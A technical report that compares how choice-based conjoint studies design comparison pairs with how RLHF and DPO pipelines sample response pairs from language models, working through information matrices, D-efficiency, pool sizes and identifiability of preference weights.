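# Choosing comparison pairs from a language model's samples instead of a designed attribute grid

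## How conjoint studies and RLHF obtain the pairs people compare

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that market researchers, transport planners and health economists use to measure what people value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In both, a person usually picks one of two options, but the options come from different sources. A conjoint researcher studying how buyers weigh price against battery life can show them a cheap laptop with a long battery life, even if no shop sells one. An RLHF team studying how people weigh brevity against completeness needs a short but complete answer to show them, and usually has to wait for the model to produce one.

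A team that cannot freely choose what to compare may need more labels to learn the same thing, and some preferences may go undetected no matter how many labels it collects.

### Setting the options: choice-based conjoint

In a choice-based conjoint study, the researcher describes each option by a few attributes that may affect the choice. Each attribute takes one of a few levels, and a profile consists of one level for every attribute. *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021) uses the example of a laptop with three attributes: processor (Intel Core i3, i5 or i7), storage (256 GB, 512 GB or 1 TB) and price ($1,500, $1,800 or $2,100). Three attributes at three levels give 27 profiles, which together make up the full factorial grid. The respondent sees a series of choice sets, here pairs of profiles shown side by side, and picks one profile from each. The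 27 profiles give 27 × 27 = 729 possible choice sets, or 351 after removing pairs of identical laptops and counting each remaining pair once regardless of order.

No respondent sees all of these, so the researcher has to choose which ones to show. Even a survey of six choice sets has too many possible designs to check them all. Bliemer and Rose count about 1.47 × 10¹⁷, treating each reordering of the same six sets as a new design. Ignoring order leaves about 2 × 10¹⁴. Researchers therefore let an algorithm search for a good design, draw choice sets at random, or use a balanced fraction of the grid.

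Language-model developers also use such fractions when they control the factors. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on an open Japanese and English model, describes how the team chose among eight candidate text collections for a late phase of training. Including or excluding each collection gives 256 possible combinations. The team trained on 16 of them, selected so that each collection's average effect could be estimated separately from the interactions between any two collections. This worked because the team could directly include or exclude each collection, whereas developers can't directly set how complete a sampled response is.

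The conjoint researcher also decides how far apart the levels lie. Bliemer and Rose point out that prices from $10 to $50 give smaller standard errors than prices from $25 to $30. Realism limits the design, because researchers exclude combinations that respondents would find absurd. Even a designed grid is therefore incomplete, but the researcher chose which combinations to leave out and so knows what is missing.

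Once the answers are in, the researcher fits a logit model. It gives each profile a utility, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and makes the probability of choosing a profile proportional to the exponential of its utility. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the attribute vectors of the two laptops and $w$ for the weights that the study is meant to estimate. Then

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \frac{e^{w^\top a_1}}{e^{w^\top a_1} + e^{w^\top a_2}}.$$

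If the researcher codes the processor with two weights and gives storage and price one each, the laptop study has four weights to estimate. Each two-way choice provides one piece of information, so the study needs at least four choice sets. Bliemer and Rose report that researchers often use two or three times that many.

### Sampling the options: RLHF and DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. RLHF researchers call this distribution over responses the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on good example answers.

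Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the standard pipeline to statisticians. The team samples responses to a prompt, and a labeller picks the better of two. In the paper's running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises the user to check a recent source, and the labeller prefers this answer. The two responses differ in who they name, in length, in caution and in tone, and nobody designed those differences.

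To turn labels into a training signal, the team assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and if their rewards differ by 2.2, the one with the higher reward has a 90% chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The team then fits a reward model to make the observed labels as likely as possible. This model is commonly a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

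The last step trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers have commonly optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps and needs fresh samples from it during training.

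Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that the problem above has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

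$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So any policy has an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the probability it gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as likely as possible. LLM-jp-4 is a current model trained with fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning.

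### What one comparison is worth

The conjoint formula and the Bradley-Terry formula are the same formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit probability by $e^{w^\top a_1}$ leaves $\sigma(w^\top(a_1 - a_2))$. For RLHF, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. The features $\phi$ might be attributes that a person could name, such as length, or they might be the numbers inside a language model. Either way, with $z$ for the attribute difference,

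$$p = \sigma(w^\top z), \qquad z = a_1 - a_2 \quad\text{or}\quad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

Liu and colleagues note that fitting a reward model of this kind is a logistic regression on feature differences. The laptop study has four weights, while a reward model that takes the internal representation of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as input has 4,096. In practice, developers also adjust the rest of the network, so the linear model is an approximation.

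How much does one comparison reveal about $w$? Let $c = 1$ if the labeller picks the first option and $c = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of that one label is

$$\ell(w) = c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)z$. Substituting it in, most terms cancel and the slope of the log-likelihood is $(c - p)\,z$, the surprise in the label times the attribute difference. Differentiating once more gives a curvature of $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The sharper the curvature, the more tightly the label pins down $w$, so the information in one comparison is

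$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

Information from independent comparisons adds up, so a whole set of them has the information matrix

$$I(w) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

and its inverse approximates the variance of the estimated weights. (Bliemer and Rose give a version for any number of options per choice set, and with two options it reduces to this one.)

Because the label $c$ has dropped out, a researcher can compute how informative a comparison will be before anyone answers it, given a rough guess at $w$ from a pilot study or earlier work. The remaining terms are a scalar and a matrix. The scalar $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when both options are equally likely to win. It falls to 0.09 when one option wins 90% of the time and to about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. It would take about 25 comparisons at 99% to match the information from one evenly split comparison with the same $z$.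 Asking people to choose between a top laptop at the lowest price and a bottom laptop at the highest price therefore yields little information.

The matrix $zz^\top$ determines which weights, or combinations of weights, the label gives information about. If both responses have the same length, the length entry of $z$ is zero and the label gives no information about the weight on length. Conjoint researchers would say that the pair has shared levels on that attribute. If the responses differ in both length and completeness, a single label gives information only about the combined effect. Separating $K$ weights takes at least $K$ comparisons whose differences span $K$ independent directions. Larger differences help, since doubling $z$ multiplies $zz^\top$ by four, but they tend to push $p$ towards 0 or 1.

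DPO has the same structure, except that the gradient of the implicit reward difference replaces $z$. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses this gradient, which measures how a small change in each policy parameter would shift the predicted preference. In the simplest case, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt, the gradient is $\beta z$.

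### The design region

So far we have treated $z$ as given. In both conjoint studies and RLHF, the researcher wants to choose $z$'s that make $I(w)$ large, but the two settings differ in which $z$'s are available. The design region is the set of attribute differences that a researcher can show a labeller.

In a conjoint study, the design region contains the difference between any two profiles in the grid, except for the exclusions. The researcher fixes this region before the study begins and can write it down in full. It is the same for every respondent unless the researcher decides otherwise.

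For RLHF, Han and colleagues describe the usual procedure. For each prompt, the team draws a response pool of $d$ responses from the reference policy, and any two distinct responses in the pool can form a pair. The design region for that prompt is then

$$\{\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y') \;:\; y, y' \text{ in the response pool for } x\}.$$

Getting enough pairs is fairly easy, since a pool of four responses offers six and a pool of 30 offers 435, but the pool is random and may lack the kind of response a team wants to compare. If one response in a hundred to some prompt were both short and complete (an invented figure), a pool of four would include such a response about 4% of the time, a pool of 30 about 26%, and a pool of 100 about 63%. The range of responses the model tends to give also changes from prompt to prompt. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so a team cannot pair a short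 answer to one question with a long answer to another.

Extra draws add less variety than their number suggests if they resemble one another, and several findings suggest that they do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each open-ended query and found that they often included similar or repetitive text. To get a varied set to show people, the study had to group the responses into clusters and take one from each. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the raw and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B each write 200 continuations of a sentence about the computer scientist Grace Hopper. The chat version's outputs fell into distinct clusters, while the raw version's were scattered. The comparison covers one small, old model and combines every stage of tuning that separates the two versions, so it does not show how much of the narrowing had already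 happened in a typical reference policy. It is more directly relevant to later rounds of training, in which teams sample from a model that has been through preference training once.

### How teams have formed pairs

The simplest way to get a pair is to have the model being trained answer the prompt twice. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats this as the standard setup. Most well-known datasets depart from it, usually in ways that enlarge the design region.

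For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made RLHF widely known, OpenAI had labellers rank a set of responses to each prompt instead of judging a single pair. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta took the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next token before sampling, so a high value lets unlikely words through more often and a low one keeps the text close to the most probable phrasing. Using different variants and varying the temperature both make the two responses more likely to differ, but neither lets researchers specify how they differ.

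UltraFeedback, an open dataset that many later projects have used or copied, draws its responses from a pool of many models instead of a single one. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), it takes four random responses from the pool, has a judge score them, and pairs the best with a random one of the other three. The judge was GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of five widely used open preference datasets, reports that some UltraFeedback pairs have the same score on both sides, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

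Melikidze and colleagues built a larger pool of the same kind, with 30 open models from 12 families. They also attached a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. This comes a little closer to setting an attribute, although the model may follow the instruction well, badly or not at all.

Two recent open pipelines show where practice has gone since. One belongs to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists what went into its DPO data:

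- 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the other
- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the outputs of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs from conversations of several turns

The second batch caused problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the models writing the candidate responses were probably all too good, which left too little contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. In this report's terms, the pool had many pairs, but its design region had shrunk towards zero. The developers then built pairs with the size of this gap in mind, and these worked much better than the previous Olmo's data. In a large share of the pairs, the preferred response was longer. The 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens in the GPT-judged data and 564 in the pairs from a large and a small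 model, so the developers controlled for length during DPO.

The other pipeline is smaller and closer to the canonical setup. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the project's own fine-tuned checkpoints produced all the candidates, four for each prompt. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored them, and the developers combined its scores with the language of the model's written reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. The highest-scoring eligible candidate became the winner and the lowest-scoring of the rest became the loser. The developers kept the pair only if the two combined scores were at least 1.0 apart. They also required the winner to have the longer final answer, so a short but complete answer could never beat a longer one, however well the judge scored it. This length rule restricts the comparisons more than the sampler does, since the model may well have written the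 short, complete answer, but the rule allowed it to appear only as a loser.

Pipelines like this one also reverse the order of a designed survey. A conjoint researcher picks a pair and then asks for a judgement, whereas the CantoneseLLM developers had every candidate judged and then picked the pair from the scores. That makes sense when judgements are easy to get, and Melikidze and colleagues count how many responses must be judged per prompt under each rule. A random pair requires two, the UltraFeedback rule requires four, and pairing the best with the worst requires the whole pool. Pairing a large model with a small one requires none, since the large model is assumed to win.

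### Who does the labelling

These open pipelines now mostly use another language model as the labeller. The CantoneseLLM developers collected no human preferences because they lacked the resources, and Melikidze and colleagues use a large model so that others can repeat their experiments at scale. People still label when the goal is to collect human judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called for three to five independent annotators per pair and drew the two responses from different models in a pool of 17. *Artificial Hivemind* gathered 31,250 human annotations, with 25 ratings for each response scored.

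The formula for information is the same whether a person or a model compares the pairs. When a model does the judging, $w$ describes the model's preferences, and it describes people's preferences only to the extent that the two agree. The cost of a label also depends on the judge, and it changes why the design matters. A team can make up for uninformative pairs by collecting more of them if labels cost almost nothing, but not if each label takes a specialist's time. With either kind of judge, more labels don't help if the pairs never vary an attribute on its own.

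### Drawn and then chosen

A conjoint researcher sets $z$, while an RLHF team draws a pool of responses from a sampler and chooses among the $z$'s it contains. Compared with a researcher who could set $z$ anywhere in a sensible grid, the team loses precision, because $I(w)$ is smaller for the same number of labels. The team may also be unable to recover some weights even with unlimited labels. Some of this loss may not matter, since the team usually wants a better policy rather than a table of weights.

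RLHF does not require the pairs to be sampled from the model. The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss can be applied to any two pieces of text, so a team could write a response by hand or edit one to order, and some teams do. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of small language models, describes DPO data made in both ways. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses from the model and scored them with a reward model. For instructions with explicit constraints, such as length, they constructed and labelled the pairs by hand. For safety, they first paired refusals written by people with the model's own responses, then tried using a system prompt to make the model produce the refusals itself, and adopted the second method. Sampling takes little work and yields text that the model can already write, so a team has reason to use samples even when it could write or edit responses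 instead.

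## Design efficiency when attribute differences are sampled, not set

We can't always rank two information matrices directly, because one set of pairs may give a more precise estimate of the weight on length while another gives a more precise estimate of the weight on completeness. Researchers therefore reduce each matrix to a single number. Comparing these numbers for designed and sampled pairs shows how much precision is lost by sampling, and how much of it a team can recover by generating more responses than it labels.

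### Scoring a design

The average information per comparison in a set of $N$ comparisons is $M = I(w)/N$, so $M^{-1}/N$ approximates the covariance matrix of the $K$ estimated weights.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$. As *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* explains, this minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimates. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights, $\mathrm{trace}(M^{-1})/K$. The predicted utility difference for a pair has variance $z^\top M^{-1} z/N$, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest such variance in the design region.

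Kuhfeld (1997), in *Efficient Experimental Designs Using Computerized Searches*, considers A-efficiency perhaps the most natural measure, but reports that researchers use D-efficiency more often, partly because a computer can update it faster during a search. D-efficiency compares a design with the best one, whose matrix we write $M^*$:

$$\text{D-efficiency} = \left(\frac{\det M}{\det M^*}\right)^{1/K}.$$

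The root makes the score proportional to sample size. Doubling every entry of $M$ multiplies the determinant by $2^K$, and the root reduces that factor to 2. Chrzan and Orme (2000) explain in *An Overview and Comparison of Design Strategies for Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that a design 80% as efficient as another needs 25% more observations to match it.

In 1960 the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D-optimality and G-optimality select the same designs. Their theorem is about linear regression, and it lets a design use each available point in any proportion, ignoring the need for whole numbers. The argument carries over to the logit model if we treat the weights as known and multiply each prediction variance by $p(1-p)$:

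$$d(z) = p(1-p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z.$$

The average of $d(z)$ over the comparisons in any design is $\mathrm{trace}(M^{-1}M) = K$, so the largest $d(z)$ can't be below $K$. The gap $d(z) - K$ is the rate at which $\log\det M$ grows when the researcher shifts a little of the design towards $z$. If some available pair has $d(z) > K$, using more of that pair improves the design. If no pair does, no small shift helps, and because $\log\det M$ is concave, no other design is better. So a researcher can check whether a design is D-optimal by computing $d(z)$ for every pair in the region and seeing whether any value exceeds $K$.

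### What sampling does to a good choice design

In 1996, Huber and Zwerina set out four properties of an efficient design for choice studies. Each level of an attribute appears equally often (level balance), and the levels of one attribute vary independently of the levels of the others (orthogonality). The options in a choice set share few levels (minimal overlap) and are about equally attractive (utility balance). Utility balance keeps $p(1-p)$ near its maximum of 0.25, though researchers disagree about how far to pursue it.

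A conjoint researcher achieves the other three properties by arranging the attribute levels. When a language model generates the options, these properties depend on the model's policy.

Random pairs are less efficient when attribute levels are unbalanced. If nine in ten responses to a prompt are long and the rest are short, two independent draws differ in length only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A designed study could make every pair differ in length, so random pairs would need about 5.6 times as many labels to estimate the weight on length as precisely.

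Attribute differences are not orthogonal when the attributes are correlated across the policy's responses. For example, responses that cover more points usually use more words, so longer responses tend to be more complete. The differences in length and completeness between responses are then correlated too, and the labels give a more precise estimate of the two attributes' combined effect than of either effect alone.

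Independent draws from a single policy inevitably share some attribute levels. For a two-level attribute, the chance that both responses have the same level is at least a half, and exactly a half when the levels are balanced. Profiles that a conjoint researcher draws at random from a complete grid share levels in the same way. Chrzan and Orme simulated a study with four three-level attributes, in which 300 respondents with no real preferences each answered 18 choice sets of three profiles. Random profiles were 68% as efficient as the best designs, which showed each level once per choice set. When options are equally attractive, $J$ independent draws give on average $(J-1)/J$ of the information from $J$ options spread evenly over the levels. This predicts an efficiency of two-thirds for three profiles, close to the simulated result, and a half for a pair.

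Shared levels can help in estimating interactions. Suppose that completeness matters more in a long answer than in a short one, which is an interaction between the two attributes. With levels coded as +1 and −1, the interaction enters the utility as the product of the two codes. A long, complete answer and a short, incomplete one both have product +1, so comparing them gives no information about the interaction. Comparing a long, complete answer with a short, complete one does give information, because the products differ even though the answers share a level. When Chrzan and Orme added 16 interactions to their simulated study, random profiles reached 86% of the best design's efficiency, against 80% for two methods that avoid shared levels. A team that suspects interactions has less reason to avoid shared levels than one that only wants the separate weights.

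### Two attributes, worked in full

Length is +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and completeness is +1 for a complete response and −1 for an incomplete one. Suppose both true weights are near zero, so that either response in a pair is about equally likely to be preferred and $p(1-p) \approx 1/4$.

A designed study can alternate between two kinds of pair. One sets a long, complete response against a short, incomplete one, which gives $z = (2,2)$. The other sets a long, incomplete response against a short, complete one, which gives $z = (2,-2)$. The average information per comparison is

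$$M^* = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This design is D-optimal on the grid because $d(z)$ never exceeds $K = 2$. It equals 2 for both kinds of pair in the study and 1 for a pair that differs in only one attribute.

Now let a policy supply the responses. Its levels are balanced, so half of its responses are long and half are complete, but the two attributes have correlation $r$. For two independent draws, the expected value of $zz^\top$ is twice the covariance matrix of a single draw, and multiplying by 1/4 gives

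$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\r&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = \frac{1-r^2}{4}, \qquad \text{D-efficiency} = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{2}.$$

With uncorrelated attributes the efficiency is 50%, and the whole loss comes from shared levels. At $r = 0.9$ it is about 22%.

Efficiency is low because few random pairs separate the effect of length from that of completeness. At $r = 0.9$, long complete responses and short incomplete ones each make up 47.5% of the policy's output, while short complete responses and long incomplete ones make up 2.5% each. About 45% of random pairs match on both attributes and so provide no information. Another 45% compare one common type with the other, and under 10% differ in a single attribute. Only about one random pair in 800 compares a short complete response with a long incomplete one, whereas half the comparisons in the designed study are of this kind.

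A D-efficiency of 22% suggests that the team needs 4.6 times as many labels, but it would need more to estimate each weight as precisely as the designed study does. Inverting $M$ gives each weight a variance of $2/(1-r^2)$, about 10.5 times the designed study's. The two figures differ because random pairs retain 95% of the designed study's information about the sum of the weights on length and completeness, but only 5% of its information about their difference. The D-criterion takes the geometric mean of these percentages, which is 22%. The variance of each weight depends on the average of their reciprocals, and the reciprocal of 5% dominates that average. The worst-predicted comparison is between a short complete response and a long incomplete one, where the variance is 20 times as large as in the designed study. A team hoping to train a model to be brief without leaving things out would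 want to predict this comparison.

### Buying efficiency back with a larger pool

So far the team has labelled every pair of responses it drew. The easiest improvement is to discard pairs that match on both attributes and draw again. At $r = 0.9$, this raises the D-efficiency per label from 22% to about 40%.

To do better, the team has to find the rare combinations. If it generates eight responses to a prompt, the chance that at least one is either short and complete or long and incomplete is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. With 64 responses, the chance is about 96%.

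One rare response is enough for two useful pairs. Say it is short and complete. Paired with a long, complete response, it isolates length. Paired with a short, incomplete response, it isolates completeness. Alternating between the two pairs gives

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

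This restores the 50% efficiency that random pairs would have if the attributes were uncorrelated. The variance of each weight falls from 10.5 times its variance in the designed study to twice that variance.

The team can raise the D-efficiency a little, to about 58%, by also comparing the two common types with each other and using all three pairs equally often. For each of the three pairs, $d(z)$ is then exactly 2, so this is the best design that the three types of response allow. The variance of each weight stays the same, but the variance of their estimated sum halves. For a short complete response against a long incomplete one, $d(z)$ is 6, three times the threshold, so that is the pair to add if the pool has both rare types. A pool of 64 has both about 64% of the time, and a pool of eight only about 3%. With both, the team can run the designed study in full.

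The pool that a team needs depends on how rare the mixed combinations are:

| Correlation $r$ | Share of mixed responses | D-efficiency of random pairs | Variance of each weight (designed study = 1) | Pool size for a 95% chance of a mixed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 43% | 2.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 22% | 10.5 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 7% | 100 | 598 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 2% | 1,000 | 5,990 |

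Each tenfold drop in the share of mixed responses requires a pool about ten times as large. Many teams can generate 59 responses to get a good pair, but generating 5,990 for every prompt may be impractical. At $r = 1$, mixed responses never appear, so no pool is large enough.

Selecting pairs from a pool saves labels without adding much to the text a team has to generate. At $r = 0.9$ it takes 20 draws on average to get a rare response, and each rare response is used in two comparisons, so the team generates about ten responses per label. Random pairs use only two responses per label but need 5.3 times as many labels to estimate each weight equally well, or about 10.5 responses for every label in the selected design. Rare responses are the bottleneck under both methods, but a team that selects its pairs avoids paying labellers to compare the common responses generated along with them.

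This calculation holds only if the team can recognise a rare response. Counting words is easy, but a person or a classifier has to judge completeness for the entire pool. Suppose a classifier gets completeness wrong 5% of the time. Rare responses make up only 5% of the pool, so about half of the responses it flags as rare would be common ones. Pairs that the team believes differ only in length would often differ in completeness too, and pairs that it believes differ only in completeness would often not differ at all. With small weights, the estimated effect of completeness would be about half its true size, and the missing half would show up as an effect of length. More labels would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias. The team would have to check the flagged responses more carefully, which takes less work than checking the entire pool.

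### Restricted grids in conjoint practice

Kuhfeld notes that conjoint researchers often have no orthogonal design available either, for instance because they have excluded absurd profiles or their study has many attributes.

Designers usually search a candidate set, a list of profiles that the design may use. For two attributes with two levels and three with three, the candidate set can be the full grid of 108 profiles. There are too many possible designs to check, so a program typically starts from a random one, tries swapping each profile in it for each candidate outside it, and keeps the swaps that raise efficiency. It repeats this from several starting points because a search can get stuck at a design that no single swap improves. Kuhfeld points to his 1994 article with Tobias and Garratt on using efficient designs that are not orthogonal.

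A response pool is a candidate set in this sense, and the swapping procedure would work on one, but its candidates come from sampling a language model. The conjoint program CVA, as Kuhfeld describes it, instead generates 120 candidates for a 20-profile design, using rules that keep the levels balanced. After searching them, it discards the list and tries changing individual levels of the chosen profiles. An RLHF team that only samples can't change responses this way, so it can't include a short, complete response in a comparison unless the pool already contains one.

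Steckel, DeSarbo and Mahajan (1991), in *On the Creation of Acceptable Conjoint Analysis Experimental Designs*, worked through a study of cars with five attributes (mileage, price, top speed, length and roominess) at three levels each. They ruled out three combinations as unbelievable, such as a car that reaches 155 miles per hour and gets 40 miles to the gallon. These bans remove 39 of the 243 possible profiles, including five of the 18 in a standard orthogonal design.

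Steckel and colleagues scored each design by the determinant of its attributes' correlation matrix, which is 1 when the attributes are uncorrelated. Deleting the five prohibited profiles reduced the determinant to 0.45, while searching for a new 18-profile design within the permitted set raised it to 0.99. Taking the fifth root of these determinants, as D-efficiency does, gives about 85% and 99.8%. The 85% understates the harm from deletion because it reflects only the correlations, not the loss of five profiles.

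So in this example the bans barely reduced efficiency once the researchers searched for designs that satisfied them. Random pairs at $r = 0.9$ had an efficiency of only 22%, and the two-attribute example suggests why. A team that could not use long, incomplete responses at all, but could choose freely among the other three types, could still reach an efficiency of 58%. The further drop to 22% comes from drawing pairs at random, in the proportions that the policy produces, without seeking out the rare combinations.

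Steckel and colleagues also list older remedies for unbelievable profiles. One is to draw profiles at random from a distribution with the same means, variances and correlations as the real products. RLHF teams do something close to this when they label random samples, except that the distribution comes from the policy instead of the market. The reason for the remedy is sound, since respondents may react unnaturally to products they could never encounter. Its statistical drawback is that the draws reproduce the correlations the researcher wants to break, while the search avoids unbelievable profiles without reproducing them.

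The choice of search method can also matter, because a shortcut that works well on a full grid can do badly on a restricted one. In Chrzan and Orme's simulated study, one quick method for building designs matched the best method when no combinations were prohibited, but fell to 67% of the best method's efficiency when four were. Random profiles reached 90%. (Orme worked for Sawtooth Software, which sells the program behind all three methods.) These percentages are relative to the best method under the same prohibitions, so they don't measure how much the prohibitions themselves reduce efficiency.

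### Why the coding matters, and what embeddings change

A D-efficiency of 22% is meaningful only relative to a stated benchmark and a stated numerical coding of the options. If we code the two levels of each attribute as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, every $z$ is half as large, and the determinant for the designed study falls from 1 to 1/16, although the labellers see the same pairs. The determinant for random pairs falls by the same factor, so the D-efficiency is still 22%. Comparing the determinant for random pairs under the old coding with that for designed pairs under the new one would wrongly give 87%.

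More generally, replacing $z$ with $Cz$, for any invertible matrix $C$, multiplies the determinant of every design by $(\det C)^2$, which cancels when we compare two designs. *Details of the OPTEX Procedure*, a manual for a design program from the software company SAS, also says that the coding changes the absolute value of the criterion but not the comparison between designs. With A-efficiency, the coding can change which of two designs looks better. For example, measuring length in hundreds of words instead of words changes how much the variance of its weight contributes to the average.

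Even with one coding, the benchmark may be unattainable. Kuhfeld warns that the standard 0-to-100 scale compares a design with a hypothetical orthogonal one that may not exist, so a score well below 100 may be perfectly satisfactory. For RLHF, a team might compare its pairs with an ideal grid to see how much efficiency it lost by sampling, or with the best pairs in its pool to see how well it selected. At $r = 0.9$, pairs from a pool with one rare response could score 58% against the ideal grid and 100% against the best pairs in the pool.

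There is no ideal grid when the features are an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. Nobody can choose sensible levels for thousands of such features, and most combinations of values probably correspond to no text. The natural benchmark is therefore the best subset of the available pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply D-optimality in this setting. They remove the last layer of a pretrained model, use the output as $\phi$, and choose the most informative comparisons from a fixed set of prompts with two responses each. Determinants from two models' embeddings are not comparable unless one embedding is an invertible linear recoding of the other, because otherwise the weights mean different things.

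High dimension also makes it harder to get a usable determinant. With 4,096 features, the determinant is zero until the team has at least 4,096 comparisons. The differences among 64 responses to one prompt span at most 63 directions, even if the team labels all 2,016 possible pairs, so the team would need at least 66 prompts with pools of that size.

A common fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the information matrix, which makes the determinant positive from the start. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a broader class of problems, in which people compare whole sequences of states and actions. The learner faces a similar sampling constraint there, since it can only show sequences it has reached by acting in its environment. Adding the constant makes comparisons between designs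 depend on how the features are coded, because the same $\lambda$ that is negligible for a feature varying by hundreds dominates one varying by thousandths.

A high D-efficiency also becomes weaker evidence of a good design as the number of features grows. Suppose a set of pairs matches the best design in every direction but one, where it provides only a hundredth of the information. With two weights, the D-efficiency is 10%. With 4,096 weights, it is $0.01^{1/4096}$, or about 99.9%. Yet the neglected direction might be the one that separates brevity from completeness, and the variance of a prediction along it would still be 100 times as large as under the best design.

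## Which preferences sampled pairs can and cannot identify

More labels can help when the pairs carry little information about some direction, but not when they carry none. Statisticians call a weight identifiable if unlimited labels, on the kind of pairs a team collects, would reveal its value. Fitting software will usually still return a number for an unidentifiable weight, so the team may not notice the problem.

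Suppose that the true weights are $w$ and someone proposes $w + v$ instead. Both give the same choice probability for a pair exactly when $v^\top z = 0$. If that holds for every $z$ in the design region, labels can never tell the two apart. The information matrix leads to the same conclusion, since

$$v^\top I(w)\, v = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top z_i)^2,$$

which is zero only if $v^\top z_i = 0$ for every pair. The team can therefore learn a combination of weights $u^\top w$ only if $u$ lies in the span of the available attribute differences, meaning that scaling and adding those differences can produce $u$. This can fail because of how comparisons work, because the responses never vary in some respect, or because two attributes always vary together.

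### What depends only on the prompt

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount of reward to every response to a prompt doesn't change the label probabilities. Labellers might value any answer to a medical question more than any answer to a trivia question, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show this, however the pairs are sampled or selected. Comparisons between answers to different prompts could, but few datasets contain them.

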